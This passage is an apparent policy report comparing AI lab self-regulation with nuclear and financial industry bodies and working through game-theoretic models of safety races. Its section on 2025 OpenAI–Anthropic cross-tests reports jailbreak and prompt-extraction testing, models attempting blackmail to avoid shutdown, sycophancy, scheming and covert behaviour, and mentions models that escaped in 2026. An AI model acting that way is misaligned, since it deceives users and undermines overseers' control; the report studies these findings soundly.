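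Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' position after the accident, when they believed that another meltdown at any plant could end the whole industry. The law strengthens this shared interest. If damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, the owners of all other American reactors must contribute, now more than $150 million per reactor.

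INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work for about two weeks and know which shortcuts to look for. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it has shown them to a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant was badly run has had to face peers who knew its grade. The grade also affects what the owner pays the industry's mutual insurer.

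These pressures were not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president both stepped down in 1988. Rees treats the NRC's background power as essential to INPO's authority, because an operator that ignored its peers knew that the NRC could close its plant.

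Safety improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did, because there were no non-members. The NRC also tightened its own rules in the same years. Rees's documents and interviews are good evidence of how INPO changed a plant, but they cannot establish how much of the national improvement it caused. INPO and the NRC also both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel.

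### What the AI proposals have and lack

The table compares the two industrial schemes and FINRA with the AI bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Who belongs | Who inspects | What a breach costs | Public regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the trade association | Members assess themselves | No explicit penalty | None enforcing the codes |
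| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | INPO staff and peers from other plants | A poor grade before one's peers, dearer insurance | NRC, which can close a plant |
| FINRA | Nearly every broker that serves the public, by law | FINRA examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Unsettled; three founders | Outside auditors, perhaps the authority | Not set out | None |
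| White House Accord | Six signatories | An auditor whom each company hires | No explicit penalty | None with powers under the Accord |

Both AI schemes improve on Responsible Care by providing for outside inspection. How much an inspector could learn would depend on access, which the founders have not guaranteed. But on penalties and public backing, the schemes are closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

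The labs also differ from nuclear operators in ways that no charter can change. Most utilities of the 1980s had a local monopoly, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run its reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each may gain some if the other has an accident. A well-run reactor also spends less time shut down and sells more electricity, whereas a lab that delays a model for safety loses sales. The July breach alarmed the whole AI industry, which suggests that the labs share some of the nuclear operators' fear, but each can still hope that an accident will hurt its rival more.

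Having few members would also weaken a private AI regulator. FINRA has so many members that no single broker could threaten it by leaving, even if the law allowed it. If three labs shared the cost of the Standards Authority equally and one left after a harsh report, the authority would lose a third of its budget, and its inspectors would know this when they wrote the report.

The founders could supply some of what is missing without waiting for Congress. They could pay several years' fees in advance, so that the authority would still have money if one of them left. Each could also deposit a sum that it would forfeit if an independent panel found a serious breach. The deposit would have to exceed what a lab might gain by cheating. For scale, one month of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate is about $5.4 billion. Insurers could charge more for a badly graded lab, as they do for a nuclear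 plant, though no insurer could cover a worldwide catastrophe. If a founder refused all of these measures, its rivals would have some reason to suspect that it expected to cheat or leave.

Assessing the models is another difficulty. Nuclear inspectors know what a well-run control room looks like, and FINRA's examiners work from settled rules about customers' money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay by three policy specialists, warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Tests quickly become too easy, and a model may change after it has passed. The essay adds that a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

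### Who would write the rules

Many critics expect the member developers to write lenient rules. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry set on racing ahead, and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said self-regulation was not viable. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations compare labs that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against this by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. Some observers still worry that public members' own interests can gradually move a board away from the public's priorities.

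Smaller companies fear the opposite, that the rules will be too heavy for them. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes a post in which he accepts that AI needs rules but writes: "The dispute is over who writes them." As with public regulation, a large lab could get through a complicated certification process more easily than a start-up. Open-source developers have a further worry, because a standard that required a company to be able to withdraw a faulty model would exclude them altogether.

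Hassabis replies that his plan exempts everything below the frontier, including models from start-ups and universities, and gives open-source developers a place on the board. This protects most small companies but does less for a challenger whose model has just crossed the threshold, when the established labs have the most reason to slow it down. The challenger would have to hand its unreleased model to a body founded by its three largest competitors. A fixed time limit on the review, strict secrecy and a published method for setting the threshold would reduce this danger.

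The Council on Foreign Relations specialists also propose that no AI company's money go towards deciding what counts as safe. The labs would instead pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This deals with both lenient and exclusionary rules, because the labs would have less influence over the standard. But it would lose part of the appeal of self-regulation, since somebody else would have to pay the experts who write the standard.

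A company that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC, and the SEC can refuse a rule that favours the largest brokers. The plan for the Standards Authority provides no such regulator for Cohere to appeal to if it thinks a test is unfair, or for a member of the public who thinks the test is too easy.

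## Whether trust alone can change what a rival does

A standards body without penalties could still tell each lab how careful its rivals were being. Whether that would slow the labs down depends on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Suppose two labs each choose between care (finishing their safety tests) and haste (releasing the model at once). The table gives one lab's payoffs in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

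| What the two labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 4 |
| This lab is hasty, its rival careful | 4 | 3 |
| This lab is careful, its rival hasty | 0 | 0 |
| Both are hasty | 1 | 1 |

Let p be a lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. In the assurance game, a careful lab earns 4 if its rival is careful and nothing if its rival is hasty, so its expected payoff is 4p. A hasty lab earns 3 against a careful rival and 1 against a hasty one, so its expected payoff is 1 + 2p. Care is at least as good as haste once p reaches 1/2. A lab that puts p at 0.4 expects 1.6 from care and 1.8 from haste, so it rushes. If a reliable report raises p to 0.6, the lab expects 2.4 from care and 2.2 from haste, so it slows down.

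In the prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability a lab assigns to its rival being careful. Care is then worth 3p to the lab, and haste is worth 1 + 3p. Haste is worth 1 more whatever p is, so no amount of trust changes the lab's choice.

A penalty can change what a rival does. If a hasty lab pays F with probability q, haste is worth 1 + 3p − qF, and care is at least as good as haste once qF is at least 1. A penalty of 2 that falls on half of all offenders is enough, as is a penalty of 10 that falls on one in ten. This condition does not depend on p, so a lab facing such a penalty does not need to trust anyone. It can also expect a rival facing the same penalty to take care, which gives it a new reason to trust that rival.

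A weaker penalty, such as a qF of 0.5, doesn't stop a lab from rushing in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game it lowers the p at which a lab will be careful from 1/2 to 1/4. A modest fine may therefore be worth having if the labs already want to be careful together.

### What lowers the trust a lab needs

The trust a lab needs depends on what it loses by being careful when its rival is hasty (1 − 0 in the assurance game) and what it gains by being careful when its rival is also careful (4 − 3). The threshold for p is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2.

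*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the research paper behind OpenAI's five conditions for cooperation, links each condition to a part of such a table. The figures below apply this scheme to the assurance game, changing one payoff at a time.

| Factor | What it means | Change in payoff | Trust then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A lab is more confident that its rival will be careful | None | 1/2, which the lab is likelier to reach |
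| Shared upside | Joint care is worth more | 4 to 5 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Care costs less when the rival is hasty | 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Haste gains less against a careful rival | 3 to 2 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Joint haste is worth less | 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

With these figures, half a point of protection against a hasty rival has the same effect as a whole point of extra reward for joint care. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the reward for haste against a careful rival from 4 to 2 would turn the game into an assurance game in which the lab needs a p of 1/2.

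OpenAI's summary uses USB connectors as an example of low advantage. A manufacturer gains almost nothing by departing from the standard, because its plug would not fit most devices. The paper's comparison with medicines is closer to the labs' position. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers penalize companies for their failures.

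Developers find it harder to stay careful when competition is close. If two developers are nearly level, either can take the lead by cutting safety slightly, so each has more to gain from rushing and more reason to fear that the other will.

### When the labs will meet again

OpenAI and Anthropic make such choices repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each lab is careful until the other is hasty, then hasty in every later round. Let w be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with this one. In the prisoner's dilemma, lasting care is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + w/(1 − w). Lasting care is at least as good as cheating when w is at least 1/3.

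Repetition also makes trust useful where it was useless before. If w = 1/2 and each lab chooses between this retaliatory policy and permanent haste, two retaliating labs earn 6 each over the whole game. A permanently hasty lab earns 5 against a retaliating one, which earns 1, and two permanently hasty labs earn 2 each. These totals form an assurance game, in which the retaliatory policy does at least as well as permanent haste if the lab thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival has adopted it too. With w = 0.9, a chance of one in 18 is enough. Askell and colleagues note more generally that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a "stag hunt", another name for an assurance game.

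All this depends on there being a next round. Suppose a lab values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but sees a 70% chance that somebody will win the race before then. Its w is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, which is too low for the threat of retaliation to restrain it. A decisive prize also increases the reward for cheating. If haste against a careful rival earned 10 instead of 4, a lab would need a w of at least 7/9 to stay careful. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played only once. They also consider a race in which companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which would be much better for cooperation. Lab heads who tell each other that the decisive year is close weaken the threat that might hold them to an agreement.

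Slow detection also weakens the threat of retaliation. If a rival needs two rounds to notice haste, a lab that cheats earns 4 twice, and w must be at least 0.58 for cooperation to hold. Permanent retaliation also lets one misunderstanding end cooperation for good. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, so that an error does not start a spiral of distrust. But a lab that knows it will be forgiven has less to lose by cheating.

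### A race in which teams choose their level of safety

Real developers choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works in four steps:

1. Chance gives each of n teams a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
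3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

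When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The reduction also adds an equal amount of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and the teams choose complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so they face a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, they choose complete safety.

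When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level in response to the team in second place. That team can win only by accepting a safety level lower than the leader's by more than the leader's advantage, Δ. Doing so isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is Δ/e or lower, where e is the level of enmity. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 at an enmity of 1, and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5. When each of n teams knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks.

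The table applies the authors' formulas to some example values.

| Teams, maximum capability and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

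Less enmity reduces the danger in every case. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if μ is 2, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if μ is 5. With private information, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Ignorance is always the safest condition. When skill matters a good deal, as in the rows where μ is 2, publishing every team's capability is more dangerous than letting each team know only its own, because two teams that discover they are nearly level both cut their precautions. But when skill matters less and enmity is low, publishing can be the safer of the two, as it is in the second row.

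In this model, each team already predicts correctly what the others will do, so coming to trust a rival's word doesn't make it more careful. Better relations help by lowering e, the enmity between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to do this. They also mention agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium.

A leader who thinks a rival would use powerful AI badly has a high enmity, e, even if the two get on well. Anthropic's belief that it cannot trust others to lead is enmity in this sense, and it gives the company a reason to accept more risk to win.

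Information about capability raises the danger, but news that a rival has finished its safety tests makes care more attractive in an assurance game. An inspector could in principle report that a lab had kept a rule without revealing how close the lab was to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, though, that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

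### What luck and hostility change

In the precipice model, the highest score always wins, which exaggerates how much a tiny advantage matters. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two states and uses the term "decisiveness" for the importance of small leads. A performance lead of 0.1 gives its holder a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, about 65% at 6, and over 99% at 50.

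Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less to who wins, because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they illustrate.

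They use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of how poor information can be dangerous. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had 40. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is an example of the opposite effect, since learning that the Soviets were slightly ahead led Washington to hurry a satellite programme it had neglected. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it.

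How a second-place developer behaves also depends on hostility. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a laggard with only moderate hostility, or without much capability, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The paper also warns that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks, as some drivers go faster in a car with better brakes. Shared safety research, which labs find easier to agree on than a slowdown, may therefore achieve less than they hope.

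### When danger makes care worthwhile

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 in which companies respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suppose that safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable of two companies gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on the size of this risk:

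- At low risk, the companies race, and permanent pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium of the basic model.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing can last, because each company does best by matching the other.
- At high risk, pacing remains stable, while a policy of always racing does not.

Trust matters most at intermediate risk. In one of their examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 times its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 times if it races at once. The difference is only 1.5%, but it makes slowing down alone a mistake. If the leader expected its rival to catch up and then pace alongside it, slowing down would earn it more than racing at once.

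*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines trust as the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational, rather than one that will never stop. It assumes the danger is high enough that each company would like to stop if the other did. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a great deal of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. So trust can change what a rival does, but only when the danger already makes both companies prefer a joint stop.

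The two papers also complicate the case for openness, because information helps when a rival can act on it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy about internal models makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate risk. A company that races in secret for six months, while safety research advances at half of full speed, gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. An embedded evaluator who reported on unreleased models would shorten that delay. The result differs from the precipice model's because teams there choose their safety once and cannot punish anyone later.

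*Racing to Ruin* models companies that cannot restart after they stop, so each would like the other to stop first. Quicker detection reduces what a company loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, while a larger improvement restores it.

A simpler game by Domingos and Han has a similar pattern. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe steps make a company more likely to lose everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the results for companies that are always safe or always unsafe. If an always unsafe company has less than about a 51.5% chance of losing everything,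 both companies choose to be unsafe. If that chance is above about 92.1%, both choose to be safe. Between these figures, each does best by matching the other.

Within that range, the paper's payoffs imply that a company needs less trust in its rival as the chance of ruin rises. At a 55% chance of ruin, it needs to be about 85% sure that its rival will be safe. At 70% it needs to be 40% sure, and at 90% only 3%. A developer that fears its own accident therefore hardly needs to trust anyone. But the game assumes that a company's haste ruins only itself. In a shared catastrophe, being careful would not protect a lab from its rival's haste, so the lab would have less reason to be careful alone.

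People do not all follow such calculations. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies, found that human players varied more than leading language models, whose policies were more extreme. A lab's own AI might therefore be poor at predicting what the people running a rival lab would do.

### How much one lab's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the most detailed of the recent models, offers little support for leading by example. It models three labs during the period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. A catastrophe caused by any lab harms all three, but a lab that gets there sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

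In Gan's main scenario, each racing lab devotes half its computing power to capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk then falls to 57%, achieving 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

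A voluntary pledge to keep the slow pace would not hold because Gan's labs are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by speeding up again even if the others kept their word. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord, which provides for audits but lets each company set its own speed. In the model, the audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they do not slow the race. The labs would also offset part of any improvement in safety research by speeding up. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but the faster pace would raise it to 66%.

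Gan finds one remedy that requires neither trust nor a limit on speed. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He accepts that in practice labs would delay publication or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the value of arriving early until the labs in the model chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs had good commercial reasons to race that fast. It cannot show that they do, and its percentages are not forecasts. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, but there is much less to gain.

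*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful that self-interest can lead rivals to stop racing. It models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium, with a safety level of 0.85 for racing and 1 for a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, and safely coming second is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a safety level of 0.85 means a 15% chance of disaster, and a disaster is worth 0, then even certain victory in a race is worth only 0.85. If two equally capable countries both stop, each can expect 1 − W/2, which is more than 0.85 whenever W is below 0.3. This argument would not persuade countries that expect the winner to take nearly everything.

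### Which game the labs are in

Hassabis and Amodei have both described their position as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The exchange, which Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, did not commit either company to anything.

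The evidence that labs face a prisoner's dilemma is no better. Axios sees one because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat, but this is equally true in an assurance game, where a careful lab also earns 0 against a hasty rival. Support for binding rules does not show which game the labs are in either, because in both games they would rather all be careful than all be hasty.

A lab's response to reliable news that its rival has slowed down, while laws and penalties stay the same, would distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is a small test. If OpenAI believed the delay was real and brought its own next run forward to take advantage, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. If it postponed a comparable run, that would suggest an assurance game, although OpenAI might have safety reasons of its own. If it changed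 nothing, outsiders could conclude little, because OpenAI might doubt the delay or think six weeks too short to matter. A series of longer delays by different labs would be more informative. A lab's private plans for what to do if a rival stopped would be better still, and a regulator could ask to see them.

A lab's willingness to prove its restraint is another clue to which game the labs are in. In an assurance game, a careful lab that convinces its rival can raise its own payoff from 0 to 4, so it should accept some expense and intrusion to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, proof would not change what the rival did. Promises to admit embedded evaluators are therefore evidence for an assurance game, or for a prisoner's dilemma that the labs expect to repeat, but only modest evidence, because evaluators also impress recruits and legislators.

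The game may also change as the danger grows. If the recent models are roughly right, labs that had good reason to race when their systems were weak may come to prefer joint restraint. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and he began to talk about pacing soon afterwards. A frightening accident could lead a lab head to prefer joint restraint without changing his opinion of his rivals.

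Rival labs may face different incentives. Suppose that either OpenAI or Anthropic would match the other's care, but the other would exploit it. The lab that prefers joint care must then expect its rival to rush, and will rush as well. Better information would make matters worse by confirming its fears. A lab in this position needs a rule that binds its rival.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations. With more rivals, a lab needs much more trust in each. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and being careful is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all four are careful too. If the rivals decide independently, the lab has to be about 84% sure that each one will be careful. It may need less certainty if their decisions are linked, for instance because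 they are all watching the same rival.

Promises are also less clear in practice than in the models. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they treat care as all or nothing, and that they assume companies decide deliberately and understand perfectly what their rivals have done. A real lab may cut its safety work by a tenth, or fail to notice that a test was inadequate, and its rival then has to decide whether this was cheating.

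A lab is made up of people with different interests. A chief executive may fear catastrophe while the board worries about revenue, and staff may refuse to carry out a plan that both approve. Someone who trusts the chief executive's preferences could still be wrong about what the company will do.

Gan counts only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, as do Fudenberg and Koh. The public would lose far more, so even if the companies trust each other completely, the pace that suits them best may be too fast for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to pace themselves if they took account of some of the public's losses. Liability would give them a reason to take those losses into account.

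Finally, the players in these models agree about how dangerous the technology is. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing becomes possible when their measure of risk reaches 0.5. A lab that puts the risk at 0.9 could reasonably offer to slow down, while a rival that puts it at 0.4 would see no reason to accept. The two labs might trust each other's honesty and still race, so evidence about the danger could do more to help them agree to slow down than assurances about their intentions.

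## How rivals have cooperated, quarrelled and kept their promises

In June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in late August. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the exercise as rare at a time of fierce competition. Each company gave its main rival a chance to embarrass it, so the exercise is useful evidence of how much labs will cooperate when they don't much trust each other.

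### The tests of 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Goldman wrote that the companies had evaluated each other's models before release, but according to OpenAI's account the models were already public. OpenAI's researchers used a public API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model and would have interfered with the tests.

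Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to override them. In one, the developer's instructions contained a secret password, and simulated attackers tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models also did best when a user pushed against the developer's instructions over several turns.

OpenAI then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower on resistance than o3 and o4-mini, and were most easily fooled by questions rephrased to be about the past, such as which tactics for promoting racism used to work. But when OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves, they concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap.

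The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they had no tools such as web browsing. o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers. In tests of whether models would scheme, or deceive the people they work for, o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often.

Anthropic used automated agents based on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models and its own, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's write-up. One agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model might choose to blackmail someone or leak documents.

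No model was egregiously misaligned, but all would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down in scenarios that gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All were sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and some endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

The two sets of results support the case for testing a rival's models, because OpenAI's jailbreak scores alone would have made o4-mini look safer than it was. In those tests, o4-mini was among the most robust models. In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

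The companies also reached opposite conclusions about which models refuse too much. Anthropic found that o3 wrongly refused most often, in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Both results can be right, because OpenAI asked hard factual questions while Anthropic presented unusual situations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's argument that there are too many scenarios for one research team to explore.

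Both companies published results that favoured the other, which is some reason to trust them. But neither set of results ranks the models fairly. OpenAI had developed some of its attacks against its own models and then replayed them against Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, and most of its tests used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

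The exercise left out what rivals would find hardest to share. Anthropic did not test o3-pro, and neither company examined the other's unreleased models, security or use of AI in its own research. One of the two OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 was an internal prototype, so a repeat on the same terms would not have covered it. Anyone with an API account could have run most of these tests. The companies had to trust each other only enough to relax some safeguards and expect an honest write-up.

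It is also hard to show that the tests made any model safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and harder to misuse than the models Anthropic had examined. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, and wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on.

### What they have shared since

Neither company seems to have published a second exercise of this kind, but each has continued to test the other's models without the other's participation. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes work with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, that found covert behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as well as in OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese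 companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026).

A company can test a rival's released model whether or not the rival agrees, so this safety work can continue even when the two don't trust each other. But the rival doesn't have to relax any safeguards, explain odd results or respond to the findings.

Labs have also shared some information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Most of what they exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't judge its value. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to preserve their ability to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Every developer gains if such monitoring keeps working, and the paper's recommendations did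 not include delaying products.

The companies cooperate even more readily when it suits them commercially. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which compete with theirs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from such scrutiny, and that critics such as David Sacks suspect the companies of attempting regulatory capture. The safety argument, that developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights, may well be correct. But this agreement is poor evidence that the two companies would cooperate when doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

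### Four quarrels

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Altman said at the time that he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". Amodei has since said he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision and better to pursue his own. The split probably increased the total amount of safety research, since Anthropic hired many people to do it, but it also gave OpenAI its closest competitor.

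In their second quarrel, the companies kept a commercial dispute separate from their safety work. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools in breach of terms of service that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that labs commonly evaluate each other's systems, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and both companies published the results of their joint tests a few weeks later.

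In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI was about to introduce. Altman called one of them "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", according to Goldman. Later that month, at an AI summit in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the leaders join hands for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei did not hold hands with each other. Altman later said he had been confused about what they were meant to do. The picture spread widely, but there is no sign that either episode ended or delayed any safety project.

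The Pentagon dispute was more serious. On 27 February, while Anthropic was refusing to relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. In the memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". Altman said his agreement kept similar limits, and he publicly opposed the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance.

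On the morning of the deal, Altman told CNBC that he "mostly" trusted Anthropic and believed it cared about safety. Amodei apologised for the tone of his memo and said it did not reflect his considered views. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

This is the one quarrel that plausibly weakened a safeguard. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, but would have had none if the labs had refused jointly. It is less clear that mistrust was the cause. If OpenAI thought its terms were just as protective, it had no reason to refuse, and it would have wanted the contract even if the two chief executives had been friends.

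Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect from leaders who got along so badly. About six months later, both leaders' companies were planning a standards body with Google, which was more cooperation than she had implied.

A public quarrel can occasionally help. When xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company by name. xAI published a report in August. It may have planned to anyway, but its rivals gave up nothing by criticising it, and customers learned what was missing.

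### Promises with a way out

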